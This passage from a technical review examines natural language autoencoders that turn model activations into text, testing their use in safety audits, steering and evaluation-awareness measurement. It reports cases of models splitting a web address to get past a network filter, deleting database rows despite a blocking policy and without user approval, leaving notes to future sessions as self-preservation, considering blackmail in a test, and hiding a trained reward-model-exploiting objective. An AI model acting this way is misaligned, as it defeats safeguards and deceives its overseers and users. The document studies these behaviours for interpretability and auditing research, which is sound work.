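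The results are fairly good evidence that activations encode the idea of a test when the model doesn't mention one, but they don't show that the idea affects what the model does. The method can also miss awareness that the model states openly. In one evaluation, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, which gave it material for blackmail. The model voiced suspicion that it was being tested in more transcripts than the NLA flagged. Sampling only 50 tokens from a long response explains part of this, but even explanations of tokens right beside the stated suspicion didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the percentages to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

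### Editing an explanation to change behaviour

Claims about use call for an intervention, and an NLA offers a convenient way to make one, because its reconstructor can turn an edited explanation into a vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried it on the couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", where the explanation suggested that Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit":

1. The verbalizer explains the activation at the line break after "grab it".
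2. The researchers edit the explanation so that "rabbit" becomes "mouse", "habit" becomes "house" and "carrots" become "cheese".
3. The reconstructor turns the original and the edited text into two vectors, $\hat{h}_{\text{orig}}$ and $\hat{h}_{\text{edit}}$.
4. The researchers take the difference, $\Delta = \hat{h}_{\text{edit}} - \hat{h}_{\text{orig}}$, and add it to the real activation at the line break:

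$$h' = h + s\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}.$$

5. The model writes the second line from there.

The strength $s$ is the added vector's length divided by the activation's length. At $s = 0.5$ and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

The researchers reported a success rate of roughly 50%. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where the NLA read the layer at which earlier work had located the planning. The weaker result for Opus may therefore come from reading the wrong layer, though the plan could also be spread over several tokens or the reconstruction could be too imprecise.

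The experiment shows that the edit affects the rhyme. But because the edited explanation contains the word "mouse", the vector may make the model more likely to write "mouse" at some point, whether or not the model had a plan at the line break.

A second experiment avoids this weakness. The system prompt contained a formula that gave a reward of 0.2 for an even number and nothing for an odd one, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The explanations suggested that the model knew even numbers earned the reward and hadn't yet decided what to answer. The researchers took five explanations of a single token, the bracket that closes the formula's tag, and changed "reward" to "penalty" in each. They then averaged the resulting vectors and added the average at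 that token. This made odd answers much more common than adding a random vector did, and every answer was still a number.

This is better evidence that the model uses what it represents about the reward, because the edit doesn't supply the answer. Making the word "penalty" more likely wouldn't turn 42 into 43. The later layers have to combine the altered information about the reward with the difference between odd and even numbers, and the answer has to depend on the result.

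The experiment doesn't quite show that the model came to believe in a penalty. The user asked for an odd number, and the model gives one when there is no formula, so a vector that merely weakened the formula's influence would have had the same effect. The behaviour was also fragile. Changing the size of the reward changed how often the model gave even numbers, and the researchers couldn't reliably reproduce the setup on Anthropic's public interface.

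Neither experiment shows that the rest of the explanation is true. Anything the original and edited texts share, including mistakes, largely cancels out in $\Delta$. For example, the explanation of the couplet quotes lines that don't appear in the prompt, such as "Wearing my white jacket", but the edit still worked. A later section covers steering experiments on mathematics problems, which add further controls.

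### A wrong result from a tool

In one case study, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

The researchers used the explanations at several tokens to piece together an account in which the model computed 491 before calling the tool, then looked back at that answer instead of the tool's. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers interpreted this as the model noticing the mismatch, not as having planned to deceive.

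They checked the account with an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly each internal feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was reading the problem. When writing its answer, the model drew on both its own result and the tool's, but more strongly on its own. The graph confirmed the early calculation but corrected the suggestion that the model had entirely ignored the tool's answer.

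This yields a claim about how X leads to Y, but the evidence for the steps between them comes from the graph. The NLA suggested what to look for, which can save a good deal of work. The graph also covers only the last steps, from the stored 491 to the reply, and doesn't show how the model arrived at 491.

### Finding a hidden objective

The auditing experiment tested whether an NLA can supply such leads when the investigator doesn't know what is wrong. It used the version of Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit flaws in reward models. Researchers had first trained this model on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 preferences reward models supposedly share, such as chocolate in recipes. They then taught it to act on 47 of these and to hide this. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the common cause of the model's odd behaviour.

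Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, while agents without one succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the reply and found the behaviour described as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, for example through a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. But the NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found, and agents that could search the early training documents soon came across the Oxford study without it.

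The comparison with sparse autoencoders isn't entirely even. Researchers trained both tools on general text that didn't include the Oxford documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so its verbalizer had already learned about the study. The experiment with invented biographies showed that an explainer can report things from memory. This verbalizer could have recognized chocolate in an omelette and then added the mention of reward models itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer inherited this knowledge and think NLA training brings it out.

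Later-layer NLAs did not mention reward models, which suggests that the activation matters too. If these NLAs also started from the altered model, their weights should have held the same knowledge. An NLA that started from an unaltered Haiku 3.5 would more clearly separate the effect of the activation from that of the NLA's own knowledge.

An auditor may not care whether a useful lead came from the activation or from the verbalizer's memory, since either way it points to something the model has learned. The source matters a great deal, however, to the claim that the activation encodes the motive. Even if the activation does encode it, the model may not be using it, because later training may have turned chocolate into a habit that no longer depends on any thought of a reward model.

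### Safety assessments later in 2026

Anthropic has since made NLAs a regular part of its safety assessments. In June 2026, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reported on an automated investigator, a Claude model whose main tool was an NLA. The investigator read transcripts that probes and other monitors had flagged, and looked for NLA explanations that didn't fit the investigated model's stated reasoning.

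In one transcript, Mythos 5 was not allowed direct internet access, and a filter rejected a web address it had tried. The model wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable, then split the address into fragments. The explanations at those fragments described a trick to get past the filter. They are probably right, but a programmer reading the command would reach the same conclusion, so the explanations may not reveal anything beyond the text.

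In another transcript, the model stopped partway through a search that was supposed to be exhaustive, and the explanations described its token budget as running out. A counter in the prompt showed 2.43 million tokens left, so the verbalizer can't have copied this idea from the counter. Either the model wrongly believed it was running out of tokens or the verbalizer invented that belief, and the explanation alone doesn't show which.

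Anthropic tested one finding much more thoroughly. In some coding exercises used for training, explanations often suggested that the model was thinking about how a grader would judge its work, though it hardly ever wrote this. Probes gave higher readings on the transcripts that the NLA had flagged, but sparse autoencoders couldn't measure the idea. The researchers then steered an earlier version of the model away from representations of being graded, using directions computed from pairs of prompts rather than from NLA text. The model became less likely to present minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its good conduct, or declare that it had followed instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell.

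So an NLA drew attention to a concept, and an independent experiment showed that the model used it. The concept mostly affected the model's style, and being graded was not the only cause of these stylistic habits. When the researchers made the exercises look more like real use, the habits became rarer, but measured awareness of a grader fell only modestly.

The following month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 listed six themes that recurred in flagged transcripts, mostly from an early snapshot of the model. They included imagined graders, awareness of inventing facts, and notes to future sessions as a form of self-preservation. In one case, a policy had blocked the model from deleting rows in a database, but the model found a workaround and deleted them without asking the user. Just before the deletion, the explanation suggested that the user had approved it, though the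 user had not. If the model did hold this false belief, it would matter whether the belief led to the deletion. To find out, researchers would have to remove the belief and see whether the model still deleted the rows.

In the June card, Anthropic wrote that such explanations by themselves show the model associating its situation with a concept, but do not establish that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. Anthropic's measurements of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 give another reason for caution. Probes, NLA explanations and direct follow-up questions all indicated high rates of awareness, but the three methods agreed only weakly about which transcripts showed it.

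## Checking the separate claims in an explanation

An NLA explanation usually makes several claims, and some can be true while others are false. The FVE hides this mixture, because it gives one number for a whole set of explanations. Researchers therefore take explanations apart and check whether the source text supports each claim and whether the reconstructor relies on it. The full procedure has five steps:

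1. A language model splits the explanation into separate claims.
2. A judge, usually also a language model, compares each claim with the text that the target model had read up to that token.
3. An editor deletes one claim, or flips it to a rival such as "5 dollars" for "4 dollars", and leaves the rest alone.
4. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from both versions. If the edited version does worse, the reconstruction depends on that claim.
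5. Another reconstructor, which never trained with this verbalizer, repeats the comparison.

### One explanation, claim by claim

Dingeto's *Train the Model, Not the Reader* carries out all five steps on invented stories, where the right answers are known exactly. Dingeto trained small language models on 120,000 stories made from a template with blanks for a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The verbalizer reads an activation from a point where only the name, place and object have appeared. The activation can't hold the activity or the ending, because the story hasn't reached them yet.

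In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and she later juggles and finds a bead. The explanation puts her at a market with a mirror, then has her paint and find a shell. To score it, Dingeto takes the cosine between the original activation $h$ and the rebuilt one $\hat{h}$ and rescales it:

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\cos(\hat{h}, h) - c_0}{1 - c_0},$$

where $c_0$ is the average cosine between rebuilt activations and activations they don't belong to. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This explanation scores 0.94, although four of its five details are wrong. Flipping them one at a time gives the following drops:

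| Claim | True value | Drop in score when flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The name is Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| She is at the market | Forest | 0.10 |
| She carries a mirror | Compass | 0.11 |
| She goes on to paint | Juggle | 0.14 |
| She finds a shell | Bead | 0.00 |

Dingeto calls a claim grounded if flipping it lowers the score by more than a threshold, here 0.05. By this test, three false claims are grounded and the one true claim isn't. The painting is the oddest case, since the activation can't contain any activity, so the reconstructor must be using the word "paint" to recover something else about the story. The reconstruction loss permits this kind of private code, in which false wording is useful to a reconstructor that has learned to decode it.

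Swapping in another reconstructor shows that the code is specific to this pair of models. Across the training runs, 53% to 89% of claims in the affected blanks were grounded with the original reconstructor, but only 8% to 23% with an independent one. True claims stayed grounded after the swap. They would have lost their effect too if the independent reconstructor were simply worse at reconstructing activations. Dingeto found such codes in all five runs of standard training.

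The flips themselves need checking. One editing model changed only the intended claim in 68% of cases. It often rewrote nearby text too, which made about seven times as many claims look grounded as really were. Dingeto used another model, whose edits were valid 99% of the time.

### Three judges for one text

Natural text does not come from a template with known answers, so researchers rely on judges. Lek and colleagues use one language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in three roles and control what information it receives in each.

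| Judge | What it sees | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | The explanation and a question with candidate answers | Which answer is correct |
| Source support | The explanation and the source text | Whether the text supports each claim, contradicts it or does neither |
| Writing | The explanation only | Where the wording is unclear, contradictory or repetitive |

The usefulness judge can't see the source text, because seeing it would let the judge answer without the explanation. The judge answers questions about properties such as the text's topic, sentiment and tense. It also has to pick the true continuation of a passage from ten candidates and predict whether the target model will answer a user, refuse or ask for clarification.

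The four open NLAs released by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did well on usefulness and badly on support:

| Target model | Questions about the text answered correctly | Continuation identified | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the text taken up by such claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
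| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

Researchers call a claim a confabulation if its source doesn't support it. Even when an explanation is made up mostly of confabulations, a reader can use it to pick the right continuation from ten passages 98% of the time. This may take little more than knowing the subject, which a text can get right even if every name in it is wrong.

Lek and colleagues therefore added a harder test with pairs of similar sources, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". The judge answers a question about one source, such as who lent the book, using either that source's explanation or the other's. The score is

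$$\ln\frac{p(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{own explanation})}{p(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{other explanation})}.$$

An explanation that says only that someone lent a book scores zero. Reconstruction training raised the average score from 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4, depending on the model. A score of 2.4 means that the right explanation makes the correct answer about eleven times as probable as the wrong explanation does.

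But most of this gap comes from the wrong explanation misleading the judge. The right explanation raises the probability of the correct answer from 50% with no explanation to a typical value between 68% and 82%. It does add specific information, but less than the ratio suggests.

Denamganaï found a similar limit using real conversations and two of the released NLAs. A language model wrote a true account of each conversation, then made false versions by changing one or two claims. A judge had to rank the true account above the false ones. With the NLA explanation, the judge achieved 12% of the possible improvement over a judge with mismatched evidence for Qwen2.5-7B, and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. With the conversation itself, the judge achieved 92% to 100%. The explanations were much more useful for identifying which of several conversations an account described.

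So the explanations convey the general subject but few of the details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, using Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract and judge claims. For a passage about Korean history, a claim might name the theme (records of the Joseon dynasty), an entity (a figure called Jungjong) or a detail such as a quotation. According to Zhang and Turner's account of these results, 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% for entities and 24% for details.

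### What the reconstructor relies on

If the reconstructor ignored false claims, its error could be used to identify them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting true claims worsened reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was noisy within single explanations, so they consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any particular claim.

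False claims related to the text also mattered more than unrelated ones. One explanation included the false claim that a passage about Korean historical records cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Deleting that claim also removes a correct hint about Korea. In the Jonn Hart example, the real surname was Grizzell, and two of the invented ones were Gellell and Ellzell. These names may likewise give the reconstructor some information about how the real one is spelled.

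Flipping a claim separates the detail from the theme better than deleting it. Changing one Korean king to another, for example, leaves Korea and the monarchy in the text. Dingeto flipped 1,517 specific claims in explanations from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The explanations scored 0.84 on average, but only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, and 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02.

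These figures are lower bounds. In a control, a related test detected only 28% of the topics that the activations were known to encode. If the flip test misses specific claims equally often, the true share would be about 7.5% instead of 2.1%. This correction is only a rough guide because the control used a different procedure. Repetition within an explanation can also hide a claim's effect, because the reconstructor can recover the original detail from another sentence.

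Edits to the whole text show what carries the score:

| Change to the explanation | Share of the score that remains |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Mask the function words | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Mask the content words | 4% |

The general meaning of an explanation contributes most to the reconstruction. A probe on single activations recovered only about 6% of specific facts after correction for chance, compared with 18% for the general subject. Many of the details that the verbalizer gets wrong may therefore not be readable from the activation, at least by a probe of this kind, and a more accurate verbalizer would leave them out.

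### Starting from false examples

The reconstruction score constrains the wording so little that the warm start might determine how truthful an NLA becomes. Zhang and Turner tested this in July 2026 by training two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with the same released code. They had the teacher write ordinary descriptions for one and false statements related to the text for the other. One false statement, for an advertisement about a Latin American textile workshop, was that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century.

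After training, they ran both NLAs on 1,000 new passages. Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations into claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1, giving partial credit to those that were partly right.

| | Ordinary examples | False examples |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Truth score after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
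| Truth score after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

After reinforcement learning, the two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, but one still made about ten times as many true claims as the other. An FVE of about 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is true.

The false examples did contain some truth, because the teacher almost always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when everything it said about that word was wrong. This may account for much of the second NLA's FVE. When Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on only the final paragraph of each ordinary example, which describes the last token, it reached an FVE of 0.67. They also cite earlier work in which removing the final paragraph made reconstruction much worse, while removing the other two together had little effect.

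*nla thought anchors* instead reports that the first sentence matters most. Its activations came from a model producing right and wrong answers, and explanations of those activations may put the important information in a different place. An auditor can't assume that the sentence that matters most for the score is always in the same position, or that it is the one they care about.

### Why studies disagree about confabulation

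Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw the rate of false claims stay roughly flat during training, while Lek and colleagues saw it rise in their reruns. Zhang and Turner saw the truth score of their ordinary NLA fall by almost two-thirds. Bazzani and Mossing write that every evaluation improved over the first 100 steps, and one of their evaluations measures the share of accurate claims.

These results come from different target models, judges and amounts of training, so they needn't contradict each other. The flat rate comes from NLAs for large Claude models, and the increases come from open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Zhang and Turner used 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in the released configuration. The starting point also matters, because an early improvement can be followed by a decline, and comparing only the first and last checkpoints would miss that pattern.

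Part of the disagreement is about what to count as confabulation. Lek and colleagues report a correlation of 0.78 to 0.96 between FVE and confabulation, depending on the model, but their confabulation index gives equal weight to unsupported claims and writing defects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that writing got worse, so the two studies agree on the writing half of the index. In the reruns, the separate measures of confabulation rose by up to 11 percentage points. FVE and confabulation both change during training, so a high correlation doesn't show that better reconstruction causes more confabulation. A different reward (Flow-NLA, covered in a later section) largely avoids the increase.

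A change in the kind of claim could also raise the error rate without making the verbalizer any less accurate about either themes or details. Take the rates for the Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% for themes and 24% for details. If half the claims are about themes and half about details, 44% are true. If training shifts the mix to one theme for every four details, the share falls to

$$0.2 \times 64\% + 0.8 \times 24\% = 32\%.$$

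The studies don't report whether this happened, but it would fit the finding that explanations become more specific and less reliable together. A low error rate also isn't enough, because a vague claim such as "The text concerns history" is rarely false but seldom useful. When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims and penalized false ones for 50 extra steps at the end of training, the share of accurate claims rose substantially. When they did this throughout training, the text became vague and hedged. This risk of vagueness is a good reason to keep the judges of usefulness and support separate.

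The studies agree more closely on the overall share of claims that hold up. Lek and colleagues found support for 7.4% of the claims made by the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, and Zhang and Turner's own NLA for that model had a truth score of 7.6%. The close match is partly luck, since a rerun by Lek and colleagues gave 16.3%. Still, for the open models tested so far, most specific claims are probably wrong.

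### Whether real explanations contain codes

Private codes appeared in all of Dingeto's standard runs, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of such codes in their NLAs. They paraphrased the explanations, translated them, and shuffled their bullet points. None of these changes lowered the FVE much, and the drop didn't grow during training. Removing contradictory claims or compressing the text to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but those edits also remove information.

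The paraphrase test can detect a code that depends on exact wording, such as an unusual spelling or a particular word order, but it can't rule out the kind of code in the Mia story. Suppose a reconstructor has learned that "market" stands for a forest. A French translation would use *marché*, which has the same meaning, so the reconstructor would still recover the forest. The FVE would hardly change, although the explanation would be false in both languages. This is why Dingeto could find that the released Qwen NLA's score mostly survives paraphrase without concluding that its claims are true.

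A more direct test for this kind of code is to swap the reconstructors, as Denamganaï did with the released NLAs for Qwen and Gemma. A reconstructor turns an explanation and several candidate accounts of the conversation into vectors, and the account whose vector is closest to the explanation's is chosen. Gemma's reconstructor picked out the true account from Qwen's explanations at least as well as Qwen's own did, so there was no sign of a private code in them. But Gemma's reconstructor did better than Qwen's on Gemma's explanations, at least when the candidate accounts kept their original wording. This suggests that Gemma's explanation model and reconstructor share some conventions that an outside reader would miss.

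Codes therefore seem weaker in real NLAs than in the invented stories, where a few interchangeable words had to carry all the information, though Denamganaï's test may miss codes confined to a few topics. Since both NLAs were poor at separating true accounts from similar false ones, codes can't be the main reason their details are unreliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still expect that reconstruction training would produce hidden codes if pushed far enough.

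### Using repetition to decide what to believe

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their advice to put more trust in claims that recur. They ran their NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token also appeared at the earlier ones. Recurring claims were more likely to be true.

How far this helps depends on how often false claims recur. Suppose 60% of true details and 20% of false ones appear again at a neighbouring token. These rates are invented, but if 24% of details are true to begin with, a repeated detail has odds of

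$$\frac{0.24}{0.76}\times\frac{0.6}{0.2} \approx 0.95,$$

which is slightly worse than even. Repetition turns a probable error into a coin flip, and further repetitions add less than the first, because the observations aren't independent. Neighbouring activations hold much of the same information, and the same verbalizer reads them all. A habit learned from the teacher could also recur at every token without being true at any of them.

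Generating more explanations of the same activation and picking the best one doesn't help much either. Dingeto had a judge choose the most truthful of five explanations. The share of false claims fell only from 74.7% to 68.8%, according to a separate judge.

### Claims that the source text can't settle

All these error rates come from checking claims against the source text, but a claim that the text doesn't support may still be true of the model. The model in the Taboo experiments was hiding the word "moon", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. When Opus 4.6 received an English prompt and its explanations mentioned Russian, a judge who saw only the prompt would have found no support for that either. Checking against the text would therefore count some of the most valuable things an NLA can report as confabulations.

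Lek and colleagues handle part of this problem by not scoring predictions about the coming text or statements about hidden computation. Their figure of more than 75% therefore excludes claims such as "the model is planning to mislead the grader" and can't be read as an error rate for them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise limit their results to claims about the input text.

Denamganaï quotes an evaluation that found a claim contradicted by the context in nearly every NLA explanation. The evaluators put little confidence in claims they can't check if the ones they can check are largely false. This seems a sensible default, because the same verbalizer writes both kinds of claim and nothing in training specifically pushes it to be accurate about reasoning, but it doesn't measure how often the uncheckable claims are false. A claim that the model suspects a test may be more reliable because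 it resembles a theme more than a detail, or less reliable because no text anchors it.

The flip test can be applied to such claims because it needs no source text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, jaisood added to explanations a sentence saying that some influence had changed the model's answer, and compared it with its negation. The reconstructor did no better with one than with the other. If that holds generally, the reconstruction reward does not train the verbalizer to report such effects correctly.

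Even a different result would not have shown how the target model reasons, because the flip test measures whether the *reconstructor* depends on a claim. The target model may not depend on the same information. In Dingeto's experiments, for example, a probe could reliably recover chosen facts from models trained to keep them readable, but patching the activations that held those facts barely changed the models' behaviour.

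## Testing whether explanations show the steps of a calculation

Claims about steps are easier to check in mathematics than in most other text. A problem usually has only a few sensible solutions, each with particular intermediate numbers. If the target model has to answer at once, it can't write those numbers down, so any that appear in an explanation can't come from written working. Hu and Greenblatt (2026), in *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, used such problems to test NLAs for three open models. They conclude that the explanations can "possibly, but definitely not reliably" show the model's reasoning.

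### Answering without written working

The test used 897 problems, about two-thirds from American middle-school competitions and the rest from Hungarian high-school ones. The prompt gave ten solved examples, asked for an immediate answer, and stated the problem five times, since repetition helps a little. The verbalizer then read the activation at the last token before the answer, about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. The verbalizers that kitft released read layer 41 of Gemma-3-27B, layer 53 of Llama-3.3-70B and layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B.

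The last token seems to be the right place to look, because most of the calculation appears to happen there. Hu and Greenblatt stopped it from drawing on the tokens between the problem and itself in all but the early layers, and this had fairly little effect.

Five copies of Claude Opus 4.7 graded each explanation, and the median grade counted. The main criteria were:

- **Output:** does the explanation predict the answer the model gave, right or wrong?
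- **Method:** does it reveal which approach the model took?
- **Values:** does it contain the numbers that the model worked out along the way?
- **Coherence:** does it contain reasoning that leads to the output?
- **Mistake:** if the output is wrong, does it identify the error that led there?

Each criterion had the same five grades.

| Grade | General meaning | For coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing relevant | No reasoning |
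| Spurious | Looks relevant but is clearly noise | For example, a solution to some other problem |
| Ambiguous | Present, but so noisy that a reader could be seeing what they hope to see | A reader could pick out pieces that might lead to the output |
| Lax | One candidate stands out from the noise | The main line of thought is reasonably clear |
| Strict | One candidate and no noise | A fully worked solution, right or wrong |

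The graders agreed almost perfectly about the output, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.985, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha was about 0.7 for method and coherence, 0.59 for values and 0.52 for mistakes. Using five graders partly compensates for the lower agreement, but the results on reasoning are less certain than those on the output.

### Results on the easiest problems

Gemma answered only 15% of the problems correctly, and Llama 18%. A model that is guessing has no reasoning to explain, so Hu and Greenblatt focus on the 123 easiest problems. Gemma and Llama each got 45 of these right.

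| Share of explanations that | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention the model's output | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| Single it out from other candidates | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| Hint at steps that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Show a recognisable line of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |
| Hint at a mistake that could explain it | – | 6% | – | 3% |
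| Identify such a mistake with reasonable confidence | – | 0% | – | 0% |

The explanations for Qwen were close to useless on this test.

The test in the first row is lenient, because explanations often end with a list of possible answers, such as "6", "12" and "10", and a small number can appear there by chance. The fourth row comes closest to what an auditor wants. For each of the two models, 16% is 7 of 45 explanations, with a confidence interval from about 7% to 30%.

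One of the best of them concerns the slope of the line through the points (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The calculation is

$$\frac{9-(-5)}{6-(-1)} = \frac{14}{7} = 2,$$

and Gemma answered 2. Its explanation contains the general formula for a slope, the fraction 14/7 and the answer 2, along with some noise such as 1.5. The fraction appeared again when Hu and Greenblatt changed the solved examples and stated the problem only once, and it also appeared at several neighbouring layers. It is therefore unlikely to be an accident.

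A verbalizer that knew only that the problem was about a slope and that the answer was 2 could just as well have written 4/2 or 6/3 as 14/7. So this verbalizer probably either read the 14 and the 7 from the activation, or read the coordinates and did the subtraction itself. The explanation doesn't mention the coordinates, which favours the first possibility, but Hu and Greenblatt point out that a verbalizer may recover more of the problem than it writes down. Even if the activation holds 14/7, that is only a fact about its content. To show that Gemma divides 14 by 7, researchers would have to change the 14 to a 21 inside the activation and see whether Gemma's answer changes to 3.

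In another problem, Llama correctly answered that a dollar buys four 24-cent cans of soup. The verbalizer's explanation describes the wrong calculation, 166 divided by 4, which would give 41.5. But it also contains 4.1666…, which is 100 divided by 24. The verbalizer would not have got this number by solving the problem it described, so the quotient may have been in the activation.

A third problem is to find the number of diagonals of an octagon. Gemma's explanation gives the formula $n(n-3)/2$ and the answer 20, but not the intermediate values, 5 and 40. Gemma may have used the formula, or it may have remembered the answer and recalled the formula alongside it. Hu and Greenblatt looked at other layers and found that the formula first appeared at layer 38 and the answer at layer 39. Gemma can also evaluate the formula when given $n = 8$. This is weak evidence that it used the formula, but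 an explanation at layer 37 describes the number of diagonals as "a known mathematical fact", which suggests that Gemma remembered the answer.

The octagon example also shows why the grading criterion matters. In the MATH test described earlier, Bazzani and Mossing gave credit for any technique that was plausible given the problem and the answer. The octagon explanation would pass that test even if Gemma had just remembered the 20.

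### The answer 561

An explanation of a wrong answer can be more informative, because a reader wouldn't expect the reasoning that led to it. One problem asks for the smallest positive integer $n$ for which neither $2^n+1$ nor $2^n-1$ is prime. The answer is 6, which gives 65 and 63, but Gemma answered 561.

Its explanation describes a question about "composite numbers with Carmichael properties" and the smallest composite number that is a pseudoprime. Carmichael numbers are composite numbers that pass a common test for primes, and the smallest is 561. The explanation doesn't mention 561, but it suggests that Gemma got the number by mistaking the problem for a well-known question about Carmichael numbers.

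Hu and Greenblatt tested this by editing the explanation and steering with the difference, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had done with the rabbit. They replaced the pseudoprime with "the smallest power of two with composite neighbors" and made a similar change elsewhere in the text. When they added the resulting vector to Gemma's activation, Gemma answered 6.

The controls greatly weaken what would otherwise be good evidence for a claim about the model's reasoning. Opus 4.7 easily guessed the same mistake from the problem and the wrong answer, without seeing the explanation. When Gemma was asked to make up explanations from the problem and the answer, it mentioned Carmichael numbers in 3 of 10 attempts. The explanation may therefore contain only what a well-informed guesser could supply.

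The steering result has a similar weakness. Hu and Greenblatt collected 65 problems where they could edit a possible mistake or an irrelevant idea out of the explanation. Steering with the vector made for the problem itself corrected 11 of them, while steering with a vector made for a different, randomly chosen problem corrected 10. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of four in either direction in a sample this size, so there is no sign that the content of the edit mattered, though a small effect could have gone undetected.

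The vectors for different problems mostly pointed in different directions, so they don't seem to share a general instruction to correct mistakes. Hu and Greenblatt think that for these problems, disturbing the activation is often enough to stop Gemma from giving its wrong answer. But in the experiment that changed "reward" to "penalty", the edited vector clearly worked better than a random one. Without the comparison to random vectors, the correction from 561 to 6 would have looked as convincing as that result.

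Llama was harder to correct. Steering sometimes changed the answer among its ten best candidates, but never to the right one. This may be partly because Llama writes up to three digits as one token, whereas Gemma writes one digit per token.

Gemma gave 763 wrong answers across the full set, and only two explanations identified a specific mistake with reasonable confidence. The other one concerned the largest integer $x$ for which $(12-x) \div 3x$ is a non-negative integer. The answer is 12, but Gemma answered 4. The explanation states that $3x$ divides 12, which would make 4 the largest possibility. Editing this statement and steering changed the first digit of Gemma's answer but did not produce 12.

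### Whether the verbalizer invents the steps

Hu and Greenblatt take seriously another explanation for all these results. The verbalizer may recover a rough version of the problem and a guess at the output, then invent steps that connect them. This would be text inversion with an extra stage of reasoning. The warm start could encourage it, because the teacher did something similar when it read a text and imagined what a model would be thinking.

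Explanations of correct answers contained far more reasoning than explanations of wrong ones, which fits this account because it is easier to invent reasoning that leads to a correct answer. Among explanations that predict the output with reasonable confidence, 27% of those for Gemma's correct answers showed a clear line of reasoning, compared with 1 of 26 for its wrong answers. This suggests that the difference doesn't arise simply because correct answers are easier for the verbalizer to read. It doesn't settle the matter, though, because Gemma may also reason more coherently when it gets a problem right.

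A more direct test compares real explanations with invented ones. Hu and Greenblatt gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the problem statements and ten sample explanations, and asked it to invent explanations in the same style without access to any activation. The reconstructor then rebuilt the activation from each explanation. A single invented explanation usually produced a worse reconstruction than the real one, but the best of ten could match it.

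Choosing one text out of ten can convey at most

$$\log_2 10 \approx 3.3 \text{ bits}$$

about the activation, which is as much as a single decimal digit. So the reconstruction score gives no sign that the real explanation carries much more about the calculation than someone with the problem statement could have guessed. It doesn't prove that the steps are invented either, since Sonnet may have guessed some of the steps that the model really took.

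The rival account would become much less plausible if it took a very large number of invented explanations to match the real one, provided researchers also ruled out that the real explanations do better through a private code. Explanations that correctly described unexpected errors would also count against it. When Opus 4.7 guessed the causes of Gemma's errors with and without the explanations, all three judges considered the two guesses definitely the same in 61% of cases. So in most cases, either the error was obvious or the explanation didn't coherently reveal it.

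### An activation oracle asked for each step

Hu and Greenblatt asked the released activation oracle for Qwen3-8B directly about the calculation: "What is the model computing? Show each step." When the oracle could read activations from the problem text, it reliably wrote plausible solutions that led to the right answer. It did so about as often when Qwen3 had got the problem badly wrong, so it was apparently recovering the problem from the activations and solving it itself.

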